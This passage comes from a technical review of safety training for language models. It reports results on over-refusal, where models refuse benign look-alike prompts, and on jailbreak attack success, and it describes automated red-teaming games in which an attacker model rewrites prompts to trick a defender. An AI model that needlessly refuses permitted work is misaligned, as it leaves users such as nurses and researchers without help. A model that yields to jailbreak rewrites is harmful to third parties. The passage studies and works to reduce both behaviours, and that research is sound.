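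| Direct, harmful only | 10.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful and benign | 6.8 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 7.2 | 54.8 | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 |

Without benign prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Refusals on XSTest barely changed, rising from 8.8% to 10.0%, an increase of three prompts out of 250. A likely reason is that the general examples contain many direct questions with helpful answers but few elaborate role-plays. In the training data, jailbreak framing therefore almost always came with a harmful request. Contrast prompts matter most where the other training data contain no harmless examples with the same cue.

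Adding benign prompts also made the model safer against attacks from other sources. Among models trained on jailbreak-style data, Do Anything Now attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time without benign prompts and 16.0% with them. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful examples learns to recognize the style of those attacks. If harmless prompts share the style, the model has to check whether the request itself is harmful, which would also help it with unfamiliar attacks.

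However, both benign tests resemble the training data. The jailbreak-style test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, and XSTest's categories guided the direct training prompts. The results show that contrast prompts work on more prompts of the same kind, but provide little evidence about new kinds.

### Training on FalseReject

FalseReject's training set pairs about 15,000 benign look-alike prompts with unusually structured answers. Each answer distinguishes the prompt's safe and unsafe readings, responds in detail to the safe one, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and ends with a summary and a note of caution.

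Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples came from Tulu-3 for ordinary chat models and OpenThoughts for reasoning models. Starting from base models kept earlier safety training from affecting the results.

The table uses their useful safety rate, which counts safe partial answers as successes both on benign prompts and on the harmful prompts in Sorry-Bench.

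| Model | Training data | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject test | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Tulu-3 | 44.6% | 57.4% | 94.7% |
| | Tulu-3 and FalseReject | 64.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| | OpenThoughts | 98.3% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| | OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tulu-3 | 53.3% | 65.5% | 91.8% |
| | Tulu-3 and FalseReject | 77.5% | 99.2% | 94.7% |
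| | OpenThoughts | 97.8% | 96.7% | 44.4% |
| | OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 99.9% | 100% | 96.7% |

Training on FalseReject greatly reduced over-refusal in the chat models without making them less safe. Their scores improved by 20 to 24 points on OR-Bench-Hard and by 34 to 41 points on FalseReject's own test. OR-Bench-Hard gives a better idea of the benefit on other harmless prompts that look harmful, because the prompts in FalseReject's test came from the same process as the training data. General ability changed little. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU rose from 52.2 to 54.0, and its score on school mathematics stayed at about 51.

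In the reasoning models, these examples do more than correct over-refusal. FalseReject's training prompts are all meant to be harmless, yet adding them raised Llama-3-8B's score on harmful prompts from 32.9% to 97.8%. This is probably because the cautious answers teach the model to discuss what would be unsafe about a request. The scoring also favours such careful partial answers. Without a run that pairs the same prompts with plain helpful answers, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the prompts and how much from the answer format.

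### Building contrast prompts from the harmful data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests more directly how close contrast prompts need to be. A "refusal trigger" is the harmless content of a harmful training prompt. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains three harmless elements: asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product. Safety training pairs all of them with a refusal.

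To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and then remove the harmful content with as few changes as possible. If GPT-4o would not answer the cleaned-up prompt, they repeated the extraction. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became one about how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely.

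GPT-4o also wrote three increasingly distant versions of each cleaned-up prompt. Level 1 kept every object and action but changed the wording, level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet prompt became just a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B that others had modified to remove most refusals. Before this training, it refused fewer than 4% of the prompts at every distance. The table gives its refusal rates afterwards. In the mixed run, the loss on harmful prompts was weighted 0.2 and the loss on benign prompts 0.8.

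| Prompts tested | Harmful prompts only | Harmful and benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up harmful prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When fine-tuned on both benign and harmful data, the model refused less often as prompts moved further from the harmful ones, but when fine-tuned on harmful data alone, it refused nearly everything, with little difference by distance. More weight on harmful prompts therefore raised the refusal rate and extended refusal to more distant prompts. Llama 2 showed the same pattern, though its harmful-only version refused fewer of the level 3 prompts (61.9%).

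Distance inside the model also predicted which ordinary chat prompts from the Koala collection the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused. But the researchers measured that distance at the last token, so the result may partly reflect that the model was already going to refuse.

### Matched prompts against general ones

As a remedy, the researchers replaced the roughly 22,000 general Alpaca examples with 248 of the cleaned-up prompts, which match the harmful data, each paired with a helpful answer. They tried this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a variant of fine-tuning that places a few agreeable words before each refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

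The table gives the percentage of benign prompts refused and of harmful Sorry-Bench prompts answered. JailbreakBench's benign prompts mirror its harmful ones.

| Model and training | Benign data | JailbreakBench benign | OR-Bench-Hard | School mathematics | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | Before training | 10 | 16.8 | 0 | 85.7 |
| | Alpaca | 96 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
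| | Matched | 56 | 59.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | Before training | 6 | 10.4 | 0 | 90.7 |
| | Alpaca | 90 | 99.6 | 30.4 | 0.5 |
| | Matched | 75 | 51.6 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2, variant | Before training | 56 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 47.6 |
| | Alpaca | 92 | 99.9 | 51.2 | 18.2 |
| | Matched | 39 | 55.3 | 1.0 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Before training | 10 | 16.8 | 0 | 85.7 |
| | Alpaca | 67 | 98.5 | 0 | 8.2 |
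| | Matched | 18 | 57.1 | 0 | 25.3 |

The matched prompts led to far fewer refusals in every comparison, but they didn't remove the effect of safety training. Although the paper's text says refusals fell below their original level, they were well above it in most of the paper's results. On OR-Bench-Hard, all four models trained with matched prompts refused more than half of the prompts.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The two benign datasets differ in size and closeness, and no run used 248 Alpaca examples. The Alpaca results are unusually bad. Llama 3 refused 96% of school mathematics problems here, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' mixture of Alpaca and safety data hardly affected general ability. The Alpaca examples may have had too little influence in this set-up, which would exaggerate the benefit of matching.

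The original Llama 2 refused only 4.9% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts when this paper scored its responses by phrase matching. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to answer nearly three quarters of them. At least one of these measurements is probably wrong, or the two scoring methods differ greatly.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about closeness. The researchers replaced the matched training prompts with their level 2 and level 3 versions and retested the supervised Llama 3. It refused 21.1% of Koala prompts when trained with the original matched prompts, 54.6% with level 2, 60.3% with level 3, and 57.2% with Alpaca. Removing a single object or action from each prompt thus eliminated nearly all of the matched prompts' advantage over Alpaca on this test. The more distant prompts made the model somewhat safer, cutting the share of harmful prompts it answered from 8.0%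 to about 4%.

### How many contrast prompts are enough?

The balance condition derived earlier implies that no single ratio of contrast prompts to harmful prompts will suit every model and dataset.

In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adding one contrast prompt per harmful prompt helped but did not fully undo the effect. Wang and colleagues added their 915 benign rewrites to the 1,000 harmful prompts in STAR-1 and tested two reasoning models on XSTest. The average score on safe prompts, with partial refusals counted as half a success, rose from 68.9% to 78.1%.

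That was probably only a partial recovery. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that STAR-1 training without the rewrites raised XSTest refusals from 1.6% to 36.4% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. If Wang and colleagues' models started from a similarly low rate, the rewrites reversed less than a third of the increase in refusals.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) shows how much the best ratio of helpful examples to refusals can vary between models. Training on refusals alone pushed three of five models above 80% benign refusal within ten steps, and the other two within thirty. When the share of helpful examples rose from 70% to 95%, ALLaM's refusal rate fell from 28.1% to 17.7% on benign prompts and only from 94.7% to 92.4% on harmful ones. With the same 95% share, Fanar refused 8.6% of benign prompts but only 79.0% of harmful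 ones. The amount of training also varied between runs, so the ratio may not explain the whole difference.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* found the best results with two or three harmful prompts per benign look-alike. With equal numbers, the harmful prompts covered too narrow a range, and at five to one, comparisons between pairs of harmful prompts dominated the loss. This ratio applies to the paper's contrastive stage, which does not train the model to refuse, so it may not support using fewer contrast prompts in refusal training.

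One contrast prompt per harmful prompt is a reasonable starting point for ordinary fine-tuning if the model refuses many of the contrast prompts before training. Developers can then adjust the ratio by measuring, on separate prompts, how often the model refuses benign requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. If they multiply the loss on harmful prompts or select the hardest ones, they will probably need more contrast prompts, or more weight on each.

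### Do the gains carry over to other look-alikes?

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TRIDENT-Core, a set of harmful prompts, either alone or with benign look-alikes from one of four sources. The table shows refusal rates as judged by a GPT model. SGTest contains harmless prompts specific to Singaporean culture, and the last column covers jailbreaks, where a higher rate is safer.

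| Training data | XSTest | SGTest | EvoRefuse test | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 15% | 66% | 60% |
| Harmful only | 55% | 54% | 98% | 81% |
| With OR-Bench look-alikes | 10% | 17% | 44% | 70% |
| With PHTest look-alikes | 10% | 14% | 41% | 73% |
| With PromptAgent rewrites | 9% | 12% | 48% | 74% |
| With EvoRefuse look-alikes | 7% | 9% | 25% | 74% |

All four sources brought refusals on XSTest and SGTest back to about their original level or lower. This is good evidence of transfer, because the OR-Bench and PHTest prompts come from different projects than either test. The model had already been through safety training, so the contrast prompts may only have restored distinctions it had learned, and a base model might benefit less.

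The choice of benign contrast prompts mattered most on the EvoRefuse test, where the EvoRefuse training prompts beat the next best source by 16 points. On XSTest and SGTest, they led by only two or three points. The larger gap is probably due in part to the similarity between the EvoRefuse training and test prompts, which were both generated from TRIDENT-Core by the same search. XSTest was not entirely independent of the method either, because Wu and colleagues had studied XSTest and OR-Bench prompts to decide how the search should alter a prompt.

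Preference training, which teaches the model to favour a helpful answer over a refusal to the same prompt, lowered refusals a little further. (Brahman and colleagues had used contrast prompts from CoCoNot for this kind of training in 2024.) With the EvoRefuse data, refusals fell to 5% on XSTest, 6% on SGTest and 23% on the EvoRefuse test, but the share of jailbreaks refused also fell, from 74% to 67%.

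Transfer can also fail. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Llama-3-8B's training data included XSTest look-alikes, but the effect did not transfer to OR-Bench-Hard. XSTest's prompts are short and follow a few simple patterns, so they may not cover the cues in longer prompts.

If a developer trains and tests on benign contrast prompts from the same generator, the test may mostly measure how well the model has learned the patterns in that generator's prompts. Test prompts from another source, preferably with different topics and sentence structures, give a better estimate of what users will experience.

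### What contrast prompts cost in safety

Training on contrast prompts usually makes models comply with harmful requests somewhat more often. Wang and colleagues' rewrites lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained without benign data refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts, and attacks on them succeeded 1.3% to 2.0% of the time. Adding 100 benign examples cut over-refusal substantially but raised attack success to between 4.0% and 7.3%.

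These comparisons can overstate how much adding contrast prompts weakens safety. A model trained only on harmful prompts resists attacks partly by refusing almost anything suspicious, and few developers would release such a model. Training on harmful and contrast prompts together generally still makes a model safer than it was before training. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, for example, adding contrast prompts lowered the share of jailbreaks refused from 81% to between 70% and 74%, but the model had refused only 60% before training.

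The loss of safety can be larger in reinforcement learning. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, replacing Alpaca with matched prompts raised the share of harmful Sorry-Bench prompts that the Llama 3 model answered from 8.2% to 25.3%. After supervised training with matched prompts, the same model answered 8.0%. It over-refused about as often as the reinforcement learning version on OR-Bench-Hard, but much more often on JailbreakBench's benign prompts.

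Some of the loss may come from contrast prompts that are harmless only because of what the user claims. If a model learns to answer whenever a user mentions research, fiction or a professional need, an attacker can get an answer by making the same claim. A prompt about killing a Python process doesn't carry this risk, because the requested information is harmless whoever asks for it.

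## Can worst-case harm and worst-case helpfulness be put in one objective?

Contrast prompts restore some balance, but the developer still has to decide how many to add and how much each should count. A two-sided objective leaves part of that decision to training. It counts both refusing a benign prompt and answering a harmful one as failures, and it concentrates on the worst of each kind.

### Three ways to combine two tails

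Let $\ell_H$ be the loss on a harmful prompt, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and $\ell_B$ the loss on a benign prompt, such as the probability of a refusal. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases, can apply to each loss separately. A developer can then add the two results, with a weight λ on harm:

$$J_{\text{sum}} = \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell_H) + \text{CVaR}_\beta(\ell_B)$$

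Another option is to minimize whichever of the two is larger:

$$J_{\text{max}} = \max\big\{\lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell_H),\ \text{CVaR}_\beta(\ell_B)\big\}$$

The developer can also minimize one under a limit on the other:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{CVaR}_\beta(\ell_B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell_H) \le \varepsilon$$

In the sum, the total weight of the harmful tail is always λ times that of the benign tail, no matter how the two errors change. This is the usual harm weight, applied to the worst cases instead of all cases.

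When the objective is the maximum of the two terms, only the larger term affects the next training step. Group robust training instead shifts weight gradually towards the worse side. If improving one side makes the other worse, training settles where the two terms are equal. The developer therefore sets the ratio between the two errors, and training finds the weights on the two sides that produce it.

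To enforce a limit, developers usually add it to the loss with a multiplier μ:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(\ell_B) + \mu\,\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell_H) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The developer chooses the harm limit ε, and training adjusts the multiplier that weights harm in the objective. The multiplier rises while harm exceeds ε and falls towards zero once harm is below it.

All three forms also need the tail fractions α and β, which can act as hidden weights. Suppose each error has a loss of 1 and each correct response a loss of 0. For a model with an error rate of *p*, CVaR is *p*/α, up to a ceiling of 1. With α at 1% for harm and β at 10% for refusals, harm counts ten times as much as refusal even if λ is 1. Once errors fill both tails, small improvements don't change the objective. Tail training therefore needs graded losses, such as probabilities.

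### Why one pooled tail fails

A simpler design would put all prompts in one pool and train on the worst fraction. This goes wrong if the harm and helpfulness losses have different scales.

Suppose a grader assigns harmful answers a loss from 0 to 10 and responses to benign prompts a loss of 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. With 500 prompts of each kind and α = 0.1, the tail contains the 100 prompts with the highest losses. If at least 100 harmful prompts have losses above 1, the tail contains only harmful prompts. The model could then refuse every benign prompt without changing the objective, just as in one-sided worst-case training.

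In supervised fine-tuning, the bias can be in the opposite direction. The loss on an example answer is a sum over its tokens. If each token has a loss of 1, a 300-token helpful answer has a loss of 300 and a 15-token refusal has a loss of 15. The tail then fills with long helpful answers, whether or not the model would refuse those prompts.

Rescaling the losses can fix either problem, but the scale determines how many refusals count as much as one harmful answer. Using a separate tail for each kind of prompt guarantees that both kinds stay in the objective, though someone still has to choose that ratio.

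### The danger-score example with both errors

The earlier worked example had mean danger scores of 2 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for look-alikes (standard deviation 1), but its training loss left out the look-alikes. A two-sided objective includes both error rates at the refusal threshold *t*:

$$\text{harmful prompts missed} = \Phi(t-2), \qquad \text{look-alikes refused} = \Phi(-0.5-t)$$

The larger of the two error rates is smallest when they are equal, at *t* = 0.75, halfway between the means. Both are then Φ(−1.25), or 10.6%. The table compares this with other objectives, using average error rates for simplicity. The last two columns show the results if the means were 4 standard deviations apart instead of 2.5.

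| Objective | Missed, 2.5 apart | Refused, 2.5 apart | Missed, 4 apart | Refused, 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, equal weights | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Maximum, harm counted ten times | 2.8% | 28% | 0.65% | 6.5% |
| Sum, harm counted ten times | 1.5% | 37% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| At most 1% of harmful prompts missed | 1.0% | 43% | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Balanced training without look-alikes put the threshold at 0, where the model missed 2.3% of harmful prompts and refused 31% of look-alikes. Equalizing the two error rates cuts those refusals by about two thirds but lets through more than four times as many harmful prompts.

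Giving harm ten times the weight also has different effects in the two forms. Minimizing the maximum sets the refusal rate at ten times the rate of missed harm. Minimizing the sum lowers the threshold further, to the point where blocking one more percentage point of harmful prompts would raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

With the means 2.5 apart, every objective in the table leads to a point on the same trade-off curve. Combining the two errors in one objective only trades one for the other, and reducing both requires a model that is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Replacing the averages with CVaR wouldn't change this, since training can only move the threshold in a single-threshold model.

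A real model is more flexible, so tail training may have an advantage. The worst cases are harmful prompts that look safe and benign prompts that look harmful. Training on both at once focuses on the distinctions the model gets wrong, and the model might learn to make them, as López-Ávila and colleagues' model did with matched pairs.

However, mislabelled prompts also collect in the tails. Suppose 1% of the prompts labelled benign are really harmful, and the model rightly refuses them with high confidence. Those prompts could then make up a fifth of the worst 5% of prompts labelled benign, and training would push the model hard towards answering them.

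### Limits on both errors in practice

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) set separate limits on harm and over-refusal for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images. Both limits were average rates of 10%, not tail losses. A scorer estimated each rate during reinforcement learning, and a multiplier for each limit rose or fell after every step.

The scorer ranked replies well but overestimated the refusal rate on benign prompts, putting it at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. Han shows that if a scorer's average is too high by *b*, a limit of ε steers training towards a rate of ε − *b*. Here the limit was 10% and the error was 16 percentage points, so the target was −6%, which no model can reach. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, which increased the penalty on refusals even though they were already rare.

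Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled replies. The table shows averages over three training runs, with harm measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 benign queries that look risky.

| Training | Harmful replies | Benign look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

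Harm fell by almost half, while over-refusal rose by about three percentage points. A system prompt telling the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to a similar level, 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the same benign queries.

This is good evidence for measuring both errors, but it doesn't test a real conflict between the limits. In the corrected runs, over-refusal stayed so far below 10% that the refusal multiplier was zero at the end. The base reward, which already favoured useful answers to benign prompts, may have been the main reason over-refusal stayed low.

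Han also found that a harm weight can have no effect in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and divides the differences in their rewards by the group's standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the multiplier scales these differences by the same factor, and the division cancels it. With standard GRPO and a corrected scorer, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of replies were harmful, compared with 8.9% without limits. The runs in the table avoid this by standardizing each part of the reward before weighting it.

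A limit can also apply to refusals alone. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does this for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations. Its method strengthens refusal of harmful prompts while penalizing any rise in the probability of refusing benign ones.

The method that comes closest to covering the worst case for both harm and helpfulness sets a limit for every prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) requires the probability of refusal to be above one threshold on each harmful prompt and below another on each safe prompt. Within those limits, training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Each training example has its own multiplier, which grows while the model violates that example's limit, so training gives more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones.

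It may be impossible to meet every prompt's limit at once. In the danger-score example, no threshold can both refuse a harmful prompt that scores 0 and answer a look-alike that scores 0.5. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tested a version that relaxes individual limits in exchange for a penalty, so that a few impossible or mislabelled examples don't dominate training.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on long Alpaca instructions and harmful prompts from BeaverTails. On the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the limits applied only on average and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, fell by 5%. With methods based on averages, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9%.

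In another of their experiments, on ranking search results, raising a fixed penalty reduced the average violation but left the largest violations almost unchanged, which suggests why a larger weight is a poor substitute.

However, the safe prompts in the safety experiment were ordinary instructions, and the main results don't include a refusal rate on look-alikes. A limit on plain benign prompts can still let the model refuse look-alikes, as in the original worked example. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to apply the benign limits to look-alikes and measure refusals on look-alikes from another source.

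### Tail objectives that cover only harm

Most formal work on rare failures has no worst case for benign refusals. Much of it builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains one reward model on people's preferences. Safe RLHF collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trains a reward model *r* on the first and a cost model *C* on the second. It then solves

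$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

for prompts *x* and replies *y*, with a further limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. Both sides are averages. A needless refusal matters only by lowering the average reward, so many good answers can outweigh a cluster of refused look-alikes.

The same problem affects harm. If 95 safety examples stay the same and five get worse by 2 units each, the average worsens by only 0.1 units. How later methods address this depends on what they treat as the tail.

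*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) guards against an estimate of the average cost that is too low by chance. The method adds a margin to the estimated cost during training, then returns the trained model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed on separate data, is below the limit. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of returning a model that violates the limit is at most δ. With δ = 10%, none of 30 trials on a small model produced a violation. The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so a model could pass while giving very harmful replies to a few prompts.

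In Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned fine-tuning, the tail consists of replies. A single model takes the tail's size, α, as an input, so an operator can change α after training. On the safety task, this model performed almost as well at each setting of α as a model trained for that setting alone.

In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues used an earlier method to train a separate model for the worst 10% of replies. Averaged over the worst 80% of replies, this model scored 9.14 on harmlessness, compared with 9.21 for the best of the models trained for a single setting. The difference was small, but the score did not count refusals of benign requests, so it could have missed a loss of helpfulness. When the task was to write positive film reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.91, so the focus on bad replies lowered the score noticeably.

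Chance-constrained fine-tuning puts prompts in the tail. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples on which the loss rises by more than a set amount during later training:

$$P\big(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}} > \tau\big) \le \alpha$$

They set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%. Strictly, this limit only counts large deteriorations, whereas CVaR also measures their size. The smooth approximation used in training does grow with their size. When a training step would break the limit, the method changes the step just enough to prevent that.

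Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on tasks where half the training data was harmful. On school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful response rate of Qwen-3.5-4B from 35.0% to 63.7%, while their method kept it at 36.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.0% to 26.7% with their method and to 63.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The method preserves the starting model's safety, including its faults, and is not designed to improve it.

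*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses group robust training. It first simulates harmful fine-tuning and records which safety examples the model starts answering harmfully. These form the vulnerable group, the rest form a second group, and training gives more weight to whichever group is doing worse. Across four later fine-tuning tasks, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 34.5% to 24.8%, with no loss of task accuracy. Training only on the vulnerable group was worse even for safety on one task, where it gave a harmful answer rate of 29.3%, compared with 20.0% for the adaptive mixture.

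Both groups contain potentially harmful prompts with safe answers, so benign prompts get no weight however training splits it between the two. Adding a third group of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, would make the method account for both harm and helpfulness.

The main results for these four methods don't include a refusal rate for benign prompts. Chittepu and colleagues report helpfulness scores and comparisons by GPT-4, and the two methods for later fine-tuning report task accuracy. Such measures can miss over-refusal, as Meta's average helpfulness score did in the Llama 2 experiment. These papers are evidence that tail objectives can control harm, but they don't show whether that control makes models refuse more harmless requests.

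### Who sets the exchange rate?

Every two-sided objective implies a rate at which it trades needless refusals for blocked harm. Stating the objective as a limit on missed harm can make that rate hard to see. In the danger-score example, at a limit of 1% missed harm, the rate is about 15 percentage points of look-alikes refused for each additional point of harmful prompts blocked. At a limit of 0.1%, the rate is about 100 to 1, and the model refuses 72% of look-alikes. A developer who thinks of the stricter limit as a small technical change may not have meant to accept that trade.

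Treating the two errors equally still requires a choice, because "equally" has at least two meanings. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless look-alikes. Equal error rates of 10.6% would mean about 11 harmful answers and 1,060 needless refusals. Giving every mistake the same weight leads to a very different threshold, about 2.6, at which the model would refuse only about 10 look-alikes but answer 72 of the 100 harmful prompts. Many people would object to the first result, and few would accept the second.

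The case for giving harm more weight is that its victims are often third parties who never agreed to the risk and the damage may be irreversible, while a refused user can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Chittepu and colleagues object to trading safety against helpfulness because this can lead to unacceptable replies in sensitive domains. Their objection supports a limit on harm instead of a weighted sum of harm and helpfulness.

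But one fixed rate for all prompts doesn't account for how much harmful answers and needless refusals vary, or for the fact that some refusals are worse than some harmful answers. Harmful answers range from insults to instructions for a biological weapon, and an answer that repeats what is already in library books may add little danger. Refusing to explain how to stop a Python process wastes a minute, but refusing to describe the signs of an overdose could lead to a death. Needless refusals may also repeatedly affect the same people, such as nurses and security researchers, whose ordinary work involves alarming words.

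Severity grades help, but developers still have to decide how many mild violations equal one serious violation. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) used 3,552 pairs of replies in which the more helpful reply was the less safe one, with violations graded from 0 to 3. Its method trades helpfulness against safety within a budget for excess severity. If a developer averages such grades, one grade 3 violation counts the same as three grade 1 violations. A budget of 0.3 would then permit grade 3 violations in 10% of cases or grade 1 violations in 30%. The grades also don't measure how much a refusal would hurt the user.

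OpenAI's safe-completion reward partly answers this question by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. Minor and severe harms count differently, but a completely unsafe reply and a completely unhelpful one both get zero, so the formula treats the two extremes as equally bad. In practice, a well-explained refusal scores above zero, so the formula usually favours it over a dangerous answer.

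Developers choose such formulas, but the companies that build services on their models may know more about the users. Han's limits let these companies contribute that knowledge, because they can state an acceptable rate for each error without knowing which training weights will achieve it. Liu and colleagues would let the risk level vary by service, but they recommend that safety policies restrict the range and that high-stakes services keep users within a tested part of it. They also acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose α, in language models or in other applications of CVaR.

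## What happened when models were trained against attacks on both sides?

A two-sided objective covers only the prompts in its training set, so it can miss some kinds of jailbreak and the harmless prompts that resemble them. Some researchers therefore train a second model, the attacker, to write difficult prompts of both kinds while the main model, the defender, learns to respond to them. Four such systems made models much harder to jailbreak. Most lowered benign compliance by a few points, but one made Llama-3.1-8B refuse almost a third of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

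### How the game works

Each round starts from a seed, a plainly worded prompt labeled harmful or benign in the dataset. The attacker rewrites the seed and should keep its meaning. It earns a reward if the defender complies with a rewritten harmful seed or refuses a rewritten benign one. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and earns a reward for answering benign prompts and for refusing harmful ones or steering them towards something safe. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new ways to cause mistakes.

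The benign seeds keep the defender from winning every round by refusing everything.

This set-up approximates a worst case for each seed. Let *R*(*s*) be the rewrites that keep the meaning of seed *s*, and let ℓ(*x*) be the defender's loss on rewrite *x*, which is high for a harmful answer or a needless refusal. Training uses the average loss over the attacker's rewrites, which can't exceed the loss on the worst one:

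$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{attacker}(s)}\big[\ell(x)\big] \;\le\; \max_{x \in R(s)} \ell(x)$$

The training loss equals the worst-case loss only if the attacker always finds a worst-case rewrite. Suppose the defender fails completely on one style of rewrite and the attacker produces that style 1% of the time. The worst-case loss is 1, but the training loss is 0.01. Training also averages over seeds, while CVaR focuses on the seeds with the highest losses.

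### Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained five models this way on 26,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged.

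A judge model decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gets two rewards, each positive or negative, one for whether its reply is harmful and one for whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker gets the negative of both rewards. It also gets a reward if the rewritten prompt has the same label as the seed prompt, which discourages it from winning by turning a benign request into a harmful one.

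Liu and colleagues prove that the defender replies safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. The proof relies on refusal always being safe, so it doesn't rule out over-refusal. It also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

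The table gives percentages before and after training. The last model is a version of Llama that others had modified to remove most refusals.

| Model | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Jailbreak-style benign prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
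| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 |

For the four ordinary chat models, compliance fell by one to five points on jailbreak-style prompts and rose slightly on XSTest. For the modified Llama, which had to learn refusal almost from scratch, compliance on jailbreak-style prompts fell by 19 points.

These results come from a version that also trains the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary prompts. Without those examples, Llama was safer (14.0% of attacks succeeded) but answered only 85.2% of the jailbreak-style benign prompts. When Liu and colleagues also removed the private reasoning the model writes before each reply, attack success fell to 2.4% and compliance with the benign prompts fell to 52.8%. On Qwen2.5-14B, removing the reasoning made much less difference to compliance.

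### AdvGame

AdvGame, from December 2025, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. Their judge picks the better of two replies, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them.

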